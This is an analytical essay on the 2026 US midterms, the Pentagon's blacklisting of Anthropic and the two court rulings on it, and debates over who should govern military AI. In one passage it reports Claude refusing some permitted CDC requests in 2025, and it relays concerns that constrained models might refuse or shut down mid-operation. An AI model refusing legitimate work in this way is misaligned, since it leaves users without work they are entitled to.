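In September, the political scientist Frances Lee made a more optimistic prediction. She expected the elections to follow the usual pattern of American midterms and called her view "falsifiable optimism". In an interview after the vote, she concluded that she had been too cautious (Sides and Lee, 2026, *What the midterm showed about American democracy*).

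There were real grounds for worry. CIVICUS's *USA* (2026), published by a global alliance of civil society groups the day before the election, describes a "tilted field":

- The government did not invite observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which had watched every federal election since 2002.
- The Justice Department planned to send about 1,000 monitors to all 50 states, mostly to Democratic strongholds. After civil rights groups sued, it declared that it would not use immigration agents or federal police for the task.
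- Federal officials collected voter data, ran error-prone citizenship checks and tried to restrict postal voting. Local election workers faced threats.
- Trump had pressed Republican states to redraw their congressional districts in the middle of the decade.

Redrawing the district maps was the most direct attempt to protect the president's party, and it largely failed. To win extra seats, a party has to spread its voters more thinly, so a strong swing against it can defeat its candidates in many places at once. North Carolina's Republican legislators drew a map meant to give their party 11 of 14 seats. Six days after the election, Lee expected Democrats to hold 10. Lee also reports that Black representation looked likely to hold steady, despite fears that it would fall after *Callais*, a Supreme Court ruling that narrowed the Voting Rights Act.

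Democrats won both chambers. Nearly three weeks after the vote, they had at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). In the Senate, they flipped seven Republican seats and reached at least 54 of 100, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). The flipped seats included Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. *2026 Election Results* (Scott, 2026), a newsletter for Democrats, listed the party as leading in two more, Alaska and Mississippi.

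Turnout was also high. About 49 percent of eligible Americans voted, the highest share for a midterm in more than a century except 2018, according to the Washington Post, as cited in Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026). The League of Women Voters, citing preliminary estimates, puts the number of ballots at about 124 million, up from 112 million in 2022. The threats to voters did not keep the national total down.

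The losers mostly accepted their defeats. Trump had said beforehand that he would respect only "honest" results and hinted he might call bad ones rigged. On election night he said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results, and he later congratulated the Democrats. Defeated candidates conceded too. Asked about the undecided Mississippi seat, the state's Republican chairman said nobody there was denying the election. Lee had expected something like this because Bright Line Watch had found that most losing candidates in the contested congressional races of 2020 and 2022 conceded publicly. Those who refused were mainly newcomers who had lost by wide margins.

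### How much a landslide can prove

A lopsided result is a weak test of manipulation. If unfair maps and intimidation gave the Republicans two points, they would not have changed the outcome of most of these races, but the same two points could decide a close presidential election. Losers also find it easier to concede when nobody would believe a claim of fraud. Lee said that the very close races would be the tougher test of whether losers accept defeat.

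Her best evidence is the number of House seats Republicans lost, which she says is almost exactly what past midterms would lead one to expect for a president with an approval rating in the middle to upper 30s. If the government had heavily skewed the election in his party's favor, the party should have done noticeably better than that. The comparison is rough, since few midterms have had such an unpopular president, but it is the right one to make. It suggests that the interference had a small net effect on House seats.

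The result does not refute V-Dem's 2025 figures, though. Those scores fell because of lower ratings for Congress, the rule of law and free expression, while the election ratings were already high. A clean vote in 2026 gives V-Dem's experts no reason to lower the election ratings, but they have little room to rise, so any large recovery in the next data release would have to come mostly from the other areas.

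Judgements since the election differ mainly on this point. Langfitt (2026) reported for NPR, in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, that political scientists saw democracy as one of the winners. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argued in *The Midterm Election Strengthened Democracy and Showed the Limits of Subversion Tactics* that the results also improved the chances of a fair election in 2028.

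The new Democratic majorities in Congress can obstruct the president more easily than they can bind him by law. They can open investigations, refuse to confirm appointees and bargain over spending. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 seats in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, and Democrats are far short of both. The strongest claim about these majorities, made by the political scientist Michael McFaul in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (2026), therefore overstates their power. He wrote that they ensure that any further attempt by Trump to undermine democratic institutions will fail.

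On the other side, Okafor (2026), in *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America’s Democracy*, argued in Time that democracy was "still in the red". Brechenmacher (2026) makes the most careful case for this view in *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health*. She accepts that the states ran the elections, many lower courts resisted unlawful orders, and attempts to prosecute the president's opponents mostly failed. But Trump's family and allies enriched themselves with little to stop them. He also fired seventeen inspectors general, the officials who look for misconduct inside federal agencies, and an election does not restore those offices.

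Brechenmacher also doubts that voters were defending democratic norms. They were angry about fuel prices and the war with Iran as well as corruption, and they might have tolerated more from a president with a better economy. Exit surveys only partly support her, since about seven in ten voters said that Congress was not doing enough to check the president. Many voters evidently noticed the problem, even if prices mattered more to them.

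There was also an early sign that losing an election does not restore the norm against presidents interfering with prosecutors. According to a headline in CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Trump orders DOJ probe*, the president ordered a Justice Department investigation over threats of impeachment.

The weak version of the deathbed claim, that checks on the presidency have eroded, easily fits all this evidence. The strong version looks less plausible than it did in March, because voters removed the president's party from control of both chambers and the president accepted the result, which would not be expected in a republic in its last stage. The next evidence on the moderate version will come in 2027, when a Congress with a motive to investigate finds out whether the executive still answers its subpoenas.

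### Does any index blame AI?

Neither V-Dem's explanation of the American scores nor Pew's comparison of the three indices mentions AI. This is limited evidence that AI played no part, because the indices are designed to measure the condition of institutions, not to identify its causes. If officials used AI to monitor critics, experts might lower a civil liberties rating, but the published number would not show why.

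Still, the events behind the 2025 fall are fairly well known, and they didn't require advanced technology. A president doesn't need AI to sign an executive order or dismiss an inspector general, and a legislature can fail to investigate without it. The AI industry did put money into the midterms, but the largest declines came before that vote and in other areas. On this evidence, Ball was right that AI arrived during the decline. Because the fall recorded so far has other explanations, a case that AI endangers the republic has to rest on what governments and companies do with it from now on.

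## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a test of constitutional limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is probably the best-documented case of a government acting against a frontier AI company that refused its terms. It tests how far American law limits what an administration can do to such a company. By December 2026 two federal courts had ruled on the dispute, one finding illegal retaliation and the other finding none.

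### From a contract to an ultimatum

The two sides agree on most of the basic facts, which Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always included the two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

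These limits existed only in writing. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter a model or switch it off once the department had installed it.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this demand general policy in a memorandum that required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the talks, exchanged emails and draft wording from December until early March.

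In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, and he did not think the law was an adequate safeguard. The government can already legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would have allowed some of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

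Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

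Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier. He called the two threats contradictory because the department was treating Anthropic as a danger in one and Claude as essential in the other. They are not quite contradictory, since a military can distrust a supplier it depends on, and the dependence makes the problem worse. But compelling Anthropic would have been an odd response to a fear of sabotage, because it would have kept the suspected saboteur's product in use.

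At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out where necessary. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this covered every cloud and chip company with a military contract, and could have left Anthropic without the computers it runs on.

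OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". The deal gave the department another frontier supplier before it issued the formal designations four days later.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer soon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

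### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems without the usual procedure for banning a contractor. Congress was concerned that an adversary might sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce" an unwanted function into it, or "otherwise subvert" it. The secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees which ones he considered.

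The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713). Its definition has a similar list but adds extracting data and ends with a vaguer verb, "or otherwise manipulate". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, quotes this wording. Congress required challenges under this law to go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It set no such rule for the 2010 law, so a challenge under that law could start in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic therefore filed one case in Washington and another in California on 9 March.

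The early rulings differed. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the designation under the 2010 law and both social media orders. Lin (2026) left the department free to switch to other AI suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation under the 2018 law. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI supply during a war. That designation, which remained in force, barred contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

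Designating Anthropic under two laws gave the government an advantage unrelated to the merits, because Anthropic had to win in both courts to clear its name.

### Why the California court found retaliation

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the 2010 law is aimed at hidden attacks, such as malicious code planted by a foreign intelligence service, and that a company arguing openly over contract terms does not fit the definition. Michael had argued in his memo that restrictive terms met the definition because they gave Anthropic an "operational veto".

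The department had also skipped steps. Neither Hegseth's determination nor his letters to Congress discussed any less intrusive measure. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed because the skipped steps were the main safeguards that Congress and the department had substituted for the usual procedure.

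The government's technical case against Anthropic narrowed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael told the court that the company was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it had no access to installed models and that the department tested each new one before use. A week later Michael wrote only about the risk in future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other company's opaque model; the difference was that the department no longer trusted Anthropic.

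A company that alleges retaliation for its speech has to show that the speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same regardless of the speech. Lin found ample evidence of motive. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in the post announcing the punishment, and Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level rose.

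The government replied that a silent refusal would have had the same result. Lin rejected this partly because the department had accepted the restrictions for two years and had raised no supply chain concern until the dispute became public. This part of her reasoning can be challenged. Hegseth had changed the policy in January, so the department's earlier tolerance is weak evidence of what it would have accepted in February. His ultimatum also tied the designation to the contract terms, and he did not ask Anthropic to keep quiet.

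But the government weakened its own reply by telling the court it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. That fear is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole problem was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The scale of the measures is stronger evidence that it was not. If the Pentagon had objected only to Anthropic's terms, it could have stopped buying from the company without the housing finance regulator having to stop too.

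Courts give the government more latitude when it responds to speech by its own employees and contractors. Lin held that this latitude did not apply, because the measures reached well beyond the government's own contracts, and that Anthropic would have won even if it had.

Lin also found a violation of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Under that ruling, the government must first notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply, unless it can show a particular need for urgency.

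Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had not shown he clearly lacked such power. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and denied due process. A president who ordered a similar boycott without insulting the company first might have a better chance in court.

The government was likely to appeal, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the next day.

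### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Neomi Rao joined it. Trump appointed both judges, and at the May hearing both had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

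The central issue was whether the 2018 law applies only to suppliers that intend harm. Anthropic argued that Congress had written it against hostile states and other bad actors. The majority relied on the ordinary meaning of the words and wrote that the question was what Anthropic does and "not *why* Anthropic does it". According to CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires malice or secrecy, so a company that controls how its model works, and thereby declines to allow certain uses, can fit both.

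They also deferred considerably to the department on national security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a covered risk. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

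That worry is more reasonable than the remote switch-off Michael had described. A model can refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. But the military uses a different version, which the department tests on its intended tasks. Such refusals are a good reason for testing, and perhaps for choosing another supplier, but they are weak evidence that the supplier is a security threat.

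The majority rejected the retaliation claim and, Reuters reports, considered it reasonable to designate Anthropic after it refused to allow the two uses. This fits their reading of the statute, because if the restrictions themselves create the risk, the department had a reason to act that did not depend on Amodei's statements to the press. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution.

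Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented solely over the meaning of the statute. In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She pointed out that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. That reading could cover many software suppliers, since almost any software licence restricts something. Henderson is a Republican appointee, so the split on the panel was not simply partisan.

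The text gives some support to both readings. Lawyers often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it, and "sabotage" and "maliciously" both suggest bad intent. But "extract data" does not, and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, which could mean that it did not require malice for the rest. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words during the law's passage indicated which threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because it is hard to believe that Congress meant to make ordinary licence terms a security risk, though the majority's reading is not absurd.

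### Where the government's measures stand

Four separate measures were in dispute, and people who say that Anthropic won or lost are often thinking of different ones.

| Measure | What it ordered | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out, in March and again in August |
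| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Military contractors must end all commercial activity with Anthropic | Lin blocked it in March and held it unlawful in August |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Anthropic may not supply national security systems | Lin blocked it in March and set it aside in August |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The department and its contractors must keep Claude out of the department's supply chain | The D.C. Circuit refused to pause it in April and upheld it in September |

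The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because "subvert" and "manipulate" are different words and only the older definition, as Lin quotes it, is plainly about an adversary. But their conclusions about retaliation are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day and the department relied largely on Michael's reasons for both.

### A security threat or a contract quarrel?

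The alarmed reading starts with the label, which rests on laws Congress wrote with spies and saboteurs in mind. The government applied them to an American company that had stated its terms openly and offered to leave. CCIA argues that the D.C. Circuit turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. The government's conduct also supports this reading. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment before anyone had written down the risk. At a hearing in California, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

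The sceptical reading is that a customer and a supplier fell out over terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. Michael described one episode that makes the concern concrete. At a meeting in December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. Anyone planning an operation would dislike that, whatever they thought of the limit itself. (Whether a company should set such limits at all is a separate question.)

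Sceptics also say that the broadest threat, Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, never took effect, which is half right. The formal designations a few days later were much narrower. In court the government conceded that no statute authorised the ban, and argued that nobody should take it literally. Lin's order names no contractor that the department punished for ignoring the ban.

But Hegseth had written his post as an order that took effect immediately, and Lin treated it as one. He never withdrew it, and when Lin asked the government's lawyers in March to agree to an injunction against it, they refused. The post had already done some damage. A threat with no legal basis can still work for a few weeks because few companies want to be the first to challenge it in court. Law firms warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers told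 the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to weapons. Lin attributed this kind of harm to the government's measures together, so nobody can say how much came from Hegseth's post alone.

Judges stopped the broad measures within a month, and by late August the government had complied with the injunction for more than five months. The government cited Anthropic's rising revenue and valuation as proof that the designation had done little harm. Lin answered that the figures came from after her injunction, so they at least partly show that the courts had protected the company. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its survival is therefore good evidence that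 judicial review worked, and does little to show that the company didn't need it.

The government's later conduct helps both sides. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House staff discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began using the model. Lin reasonably took this as a sign that nobody in government really feared sabotage. It also shows that the government had not cut ties as completely as Trump's "will not do business with them again" suggested.

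The alarmed are mostly right about what officials intended with the broad measures, though the sceptics are mostly right about how those measures ended. The narrow designation has harmed the company less than the full set of measures would have, but it is more worrying in the long run because it survived review on a reading that requires no evidence of bad intent from a future secretary's target. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, which is more than the surviving designation requires.

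The dispute has also worried people who agree on little else. The American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google all supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. So did Ball, who signed a brief ten days after publishing his essay, which made him a participant in the case as well as a commentator.

### What a rehearing could change

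On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The company also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedent and with Lin's ruling.

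The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few petitions for full-court review. The petition was apparently still pending in early December.

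If the court refuses, the panel's reading will matter more than an ordinary appeals ruling. Congress sent all challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, so no other appeals court can adopt a competing interpretation. Only the Supreme Court, Congress or the full D.C. Circuit in a later case could change the panel's reading.

If the full court takes the case, much depends on the grounds for its decision. It could find only that Anthropic deserved notice and a chance to reply, in which case Hegseth could hear the company out and designate it again. In Hesai's case, the court found that kind of error and sent the matter back to the Pentagon without cancelling the label. A ruling that the law requires hostile or deceptive intent would go much further by stopping the department from using this law against a supplier that merely insists on its terms. A finding of retaliation would protect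 outspoken companies but might not help one that refused quietly.

None of these outcomes would require the department to buy Claude. Hegseth's January policy on "any lawful use" would also remain in effect, and a company that wanted to keep limits like Anthropic's would still have to give up the contract.

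## Who should decide how governments use frontier AI

Neither court had to decide whether a company should set limits on how the government uses its model. Most people who have argued about this would rather Congress set those limits. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, complained a week before Hegseth's deadline that the two sides were haggling over rules that Congress should write. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) observed that Congress played no part even in renaming the Department of Defense, which legally requires its approval. The serious disagreement is over who should decide while Congress does nothing.

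### Elected control

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, thinks elected officials should decide. In Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, he says that a defence company that goes beyond the law in choosing whom to work with wants a "corporatocracy". His argument has three premises:

1. In a democracy, the voters should control what the military does.
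2. Officials answer to voters, and company executives do not.
3. A contract that forbids some lawful military uses gives executives part of that control.

Luckey defends the claim about contracts well. If a supplier allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide whether protecting an asset during an attack is defensive, or whether parking an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast is. The contract gives the supplier a say in those decisions.

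*In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026) similarly complains that Anthropic's prohibitions are so vague that they could give the company authority over the Pentagon and other contractors. But Thayer also expects the government simply to use another system. In 2018 Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Thayer's prediction undercuts his warning, because a company that the Pentagon can replace cannot dictate how it wages war.

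The weakest premise is that officials answer to voters. They generally do, but voters cannot punish officials for classified uses they never hear about. Nobody elected Hegseth, and he answers to a president whom people chose for many other reasons. In a republic, Congress and the courts are supposed to check officials where elections cannot, but here Congress had not acted.

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more oversight of AI companies, argues that Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean two separate things: that elected leaders command the military, and that private people must help those leaders with whatever they ask. He considers the second closer to the practice of undemocratic states. Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company restrictions on military use as to say the military should use AI however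 it wants. Public support in a poll doesn't authorize a contract term, but it does weaken the claim that Anthropic was defying the people.

### What "lawful" covers

Emil Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic", arguing that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply. According to Lawfare, he would not let a company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". That is a good answer where Congress has considered a use and decided, but it has mostly not done so on military AI. DefenseScoop (2026) says American policy rests on general Pentagon guidance about "appropriate levels of human judgment", with few limits in statute.

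Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Luckey's complaint about vague contract terms therefore applies to the government's own rules too. At present, the department these rules are meant to restrain is also the one that interprets them. In June, a Senate committee approved more detailed rules on weapons but included less on domestic surveillance than several Democratic senators had proposed. In late October, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to put limits into the yearly defence bill.

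Laws do exist for surveillance, but Congress wrote many of them when no agency had the staff to read everything it could collect. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, host Dwarkesh Patel estimates the cost of having a model watch every security camera in the United States. Assuming 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units of data a model processes) per frame, and ten cents per million tokens, he arrives at about $30 billion a year. He expects the price to fall tenfold each year, to $300 million in two years. The estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the footage, but that hardly affects his point about the trend.

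Patel also argues that people have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone carrier or email provider. This is a little too broad, because police have generally needed a warrant for long-term phone location records since 2018. His better evidence is the phone records programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Congress had let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, interpreted this to cover every phone record in the country. A secret court approved the programme for years. A government's promise to stay within the law offers less protection when it can keep its interpretation of the law secret.

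*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the executive be required to get approval from Congress before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. At present, Congress has to pass a ban to stop such a use, and the president can veto the ban. Under O'Keefe's rule, the use would be blocked unless Congress approved it. The difficulty is that the rule itself would probably need the president's signature.

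### State power and the nuclear comparison

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic must leave decisions about how its AI is used to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. His reasoning would apply equally well in a dictatorship. His Stratechery essay *Anthropic and Alignment* takes literally Amodei's remark in January 2026 that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". If AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, in his view, a company that builds it is building a power that could rival the American military, and no state will tolerate such a power inside its borders unless the company submits.

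Thompson says that today's models are not yet that powerful and that he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed. He also wants new surveillance laws.

An essay from the venture capital firm a16z illustrates the comparison by imagining that a private company, "McBombalds", had invented the atom bomb, supplied the government with bombs that had a kill switch, and kept an arsenal for itself. Anthropic similarly keeps its models and builds the next ones, but it had no kill switch for the copies the Pentagon had installed.

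Patel's first objection to the comparison is that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialization. He argues that free societies dealt with industrial weapons by regulating particular uses, without seizing every factory. This is only half right, since governments have commandeered factories in wartime, and the Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. His second objection is stronger. Because several companies can build frontier models, the government does not have to break one of them to get the capability. OpenAI's deal on the night of the deadline supports this point.

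Patel concedes that if a single company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and nobody could catch up, that company should not be private. He and Thompson therefore disagree mainly about how many companies will stay near the frontier.

Predicting that a state will crush a rival is also different from saying that it has the right to. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) notes that Thompson presents his argument as a description of how states behave. Wiblin thinks the essay moves from description to advice about what people should accept, and he is probably right, since Thompson ends by urging Anthropic to align itself with this reality. Wiblin adds that the theory fits the Pentagon's conduct badly. A government that feared private superweapons would worry about the whole industry, but this one punished a single company and signed a deal with its competitor.

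### A seller's refusal

Amodei argued that a seller may decline terms. He also argued that AI makes possible some harmful uses lawmakers did not foresee, and that a company should refuse to allow them until the law changes. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose suppliers who suit it better. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but a Semafor report that Thompson quotes casts some doubt on this. After the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a Palantir executive spoke with an Anthropic official and came to believe that Anthropic disapproved of Claude's use in the raid. Anthropic denied having objected.

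A company that refuses to sell leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere, and the Maven programme continued after Google left it. Luckey's side sees this kind of refusal as a form of government, but governing means making rules for people who have not agreed to them. Luckey told his interviewer that Silicon Valley executives could have ended up with more power over foreign policy than the president. That would be a fair worry if every capable company refused, or if one withdrew a product the military could no longer do without.

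Patel has a good test for people who sympathize with Anthropic. Suppose a Democratic administration wants to buy access to Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, and Musk reserves the right to cancel if he decides that the military is using it in a war Congress has not authorized. Patel thinks no defence secretary should accept that condition, even though it sounds reasonable and defends a power of Congress. He says he would probably have rejected Anthropic's terms too in Hegseth's place. Wiblin replies that the real contract gave Anthropic no power to cut the military off suddenly, and that the government later accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI.

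Amodei's argument is weakest where it lets the company judge which gaps in the law matter. Its customers can leave and its competitors can undercut it, but neither has any duty to the public. Diez (2026), in *Frontier Politics*, writes that the leading AI companies are free from democratic oversight but act "almost like states". Thompson has since argued, in a piece listed under Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War*, that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favour its business and challenge the government. Thayer asks what moral high ground Amodei can claim while building something that, according to Thayer, Amodei gives a 25 percent chance of destroying humanity. Thayer's objection is a reason to regulate Anthropic, but it is irrelevant to whether these two limits were wise.

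A company's refusal may not achieve much. Patel praises Anthropic for setting a precedent, but he expects that within a year of any refusal, many other developers will have models as good as the ones withheld, and at least one will sell theirs to the government. If he is right, refusing would delay a use by about a year at most, which might give Congress time to act.

### Several holders of power

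Ball believes that control by the government is not the same as control by the people, so he wants power divided among several holders. This view is compatible with substantial regulation. TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026) summarizes his proposal to oversee AI companies as regulators oversee banks, with rules for the whole company instead of for each product. He would reserve the Defense Production Act for emergencies.

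Ball also suggested two milder steps the Pentagon could have taken. It could have advised contractors not to accept policy limits from their suppliers, or written a purchasing rule that barred such limits in classified AI work. Either step would have excluded Anthropic from that work unless it dropped its limits, without labelling the company a security risk.

The weakest premise in Ball's argument is that the separate holders of power are independent. Patel lists some ways a president can pressure an AI company. The federal government issues permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces antitrust law, and has contracts with the firms that supply chips and cloud computing. Five companies that depend on one government's goodwill may all give in at about the same time. A bank-style regulator would add to the pressure. Patel fears that a hostile administration could use a vague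 term such as "autonomy risk" to ban any model that refuses to help with surveillance. Ball has a good reason for not giving all the power to the state, but he still needs to explain how companies would withstand its pressure.

### Citizens chosen by lot

The political theorist Hélène Landemore would give ordinary people a direct say. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for using randomly chosen citizens. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) set out a fuller plan with three stages. First, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft within months. People would then debate the draft online. Finally, citizens' assemblies in each country would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve or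 replace the earlier text.

A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), proposed an assembly independent of both companies and governments. The proposal concerns the speed of AI development, which they compare to a stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag and all eat well, but if one of them leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes, so each stays only if he trusts the others to stay. Similarly, companies and countries could slow down together if someone credible confirmed that everyone was complying. Evaluators hired by the companies and using the companies' own standards would not convince a rival government. The same reasoning applies to military use, since neither the Pentagon nor its supplier is a neutral judge of its own conduct.

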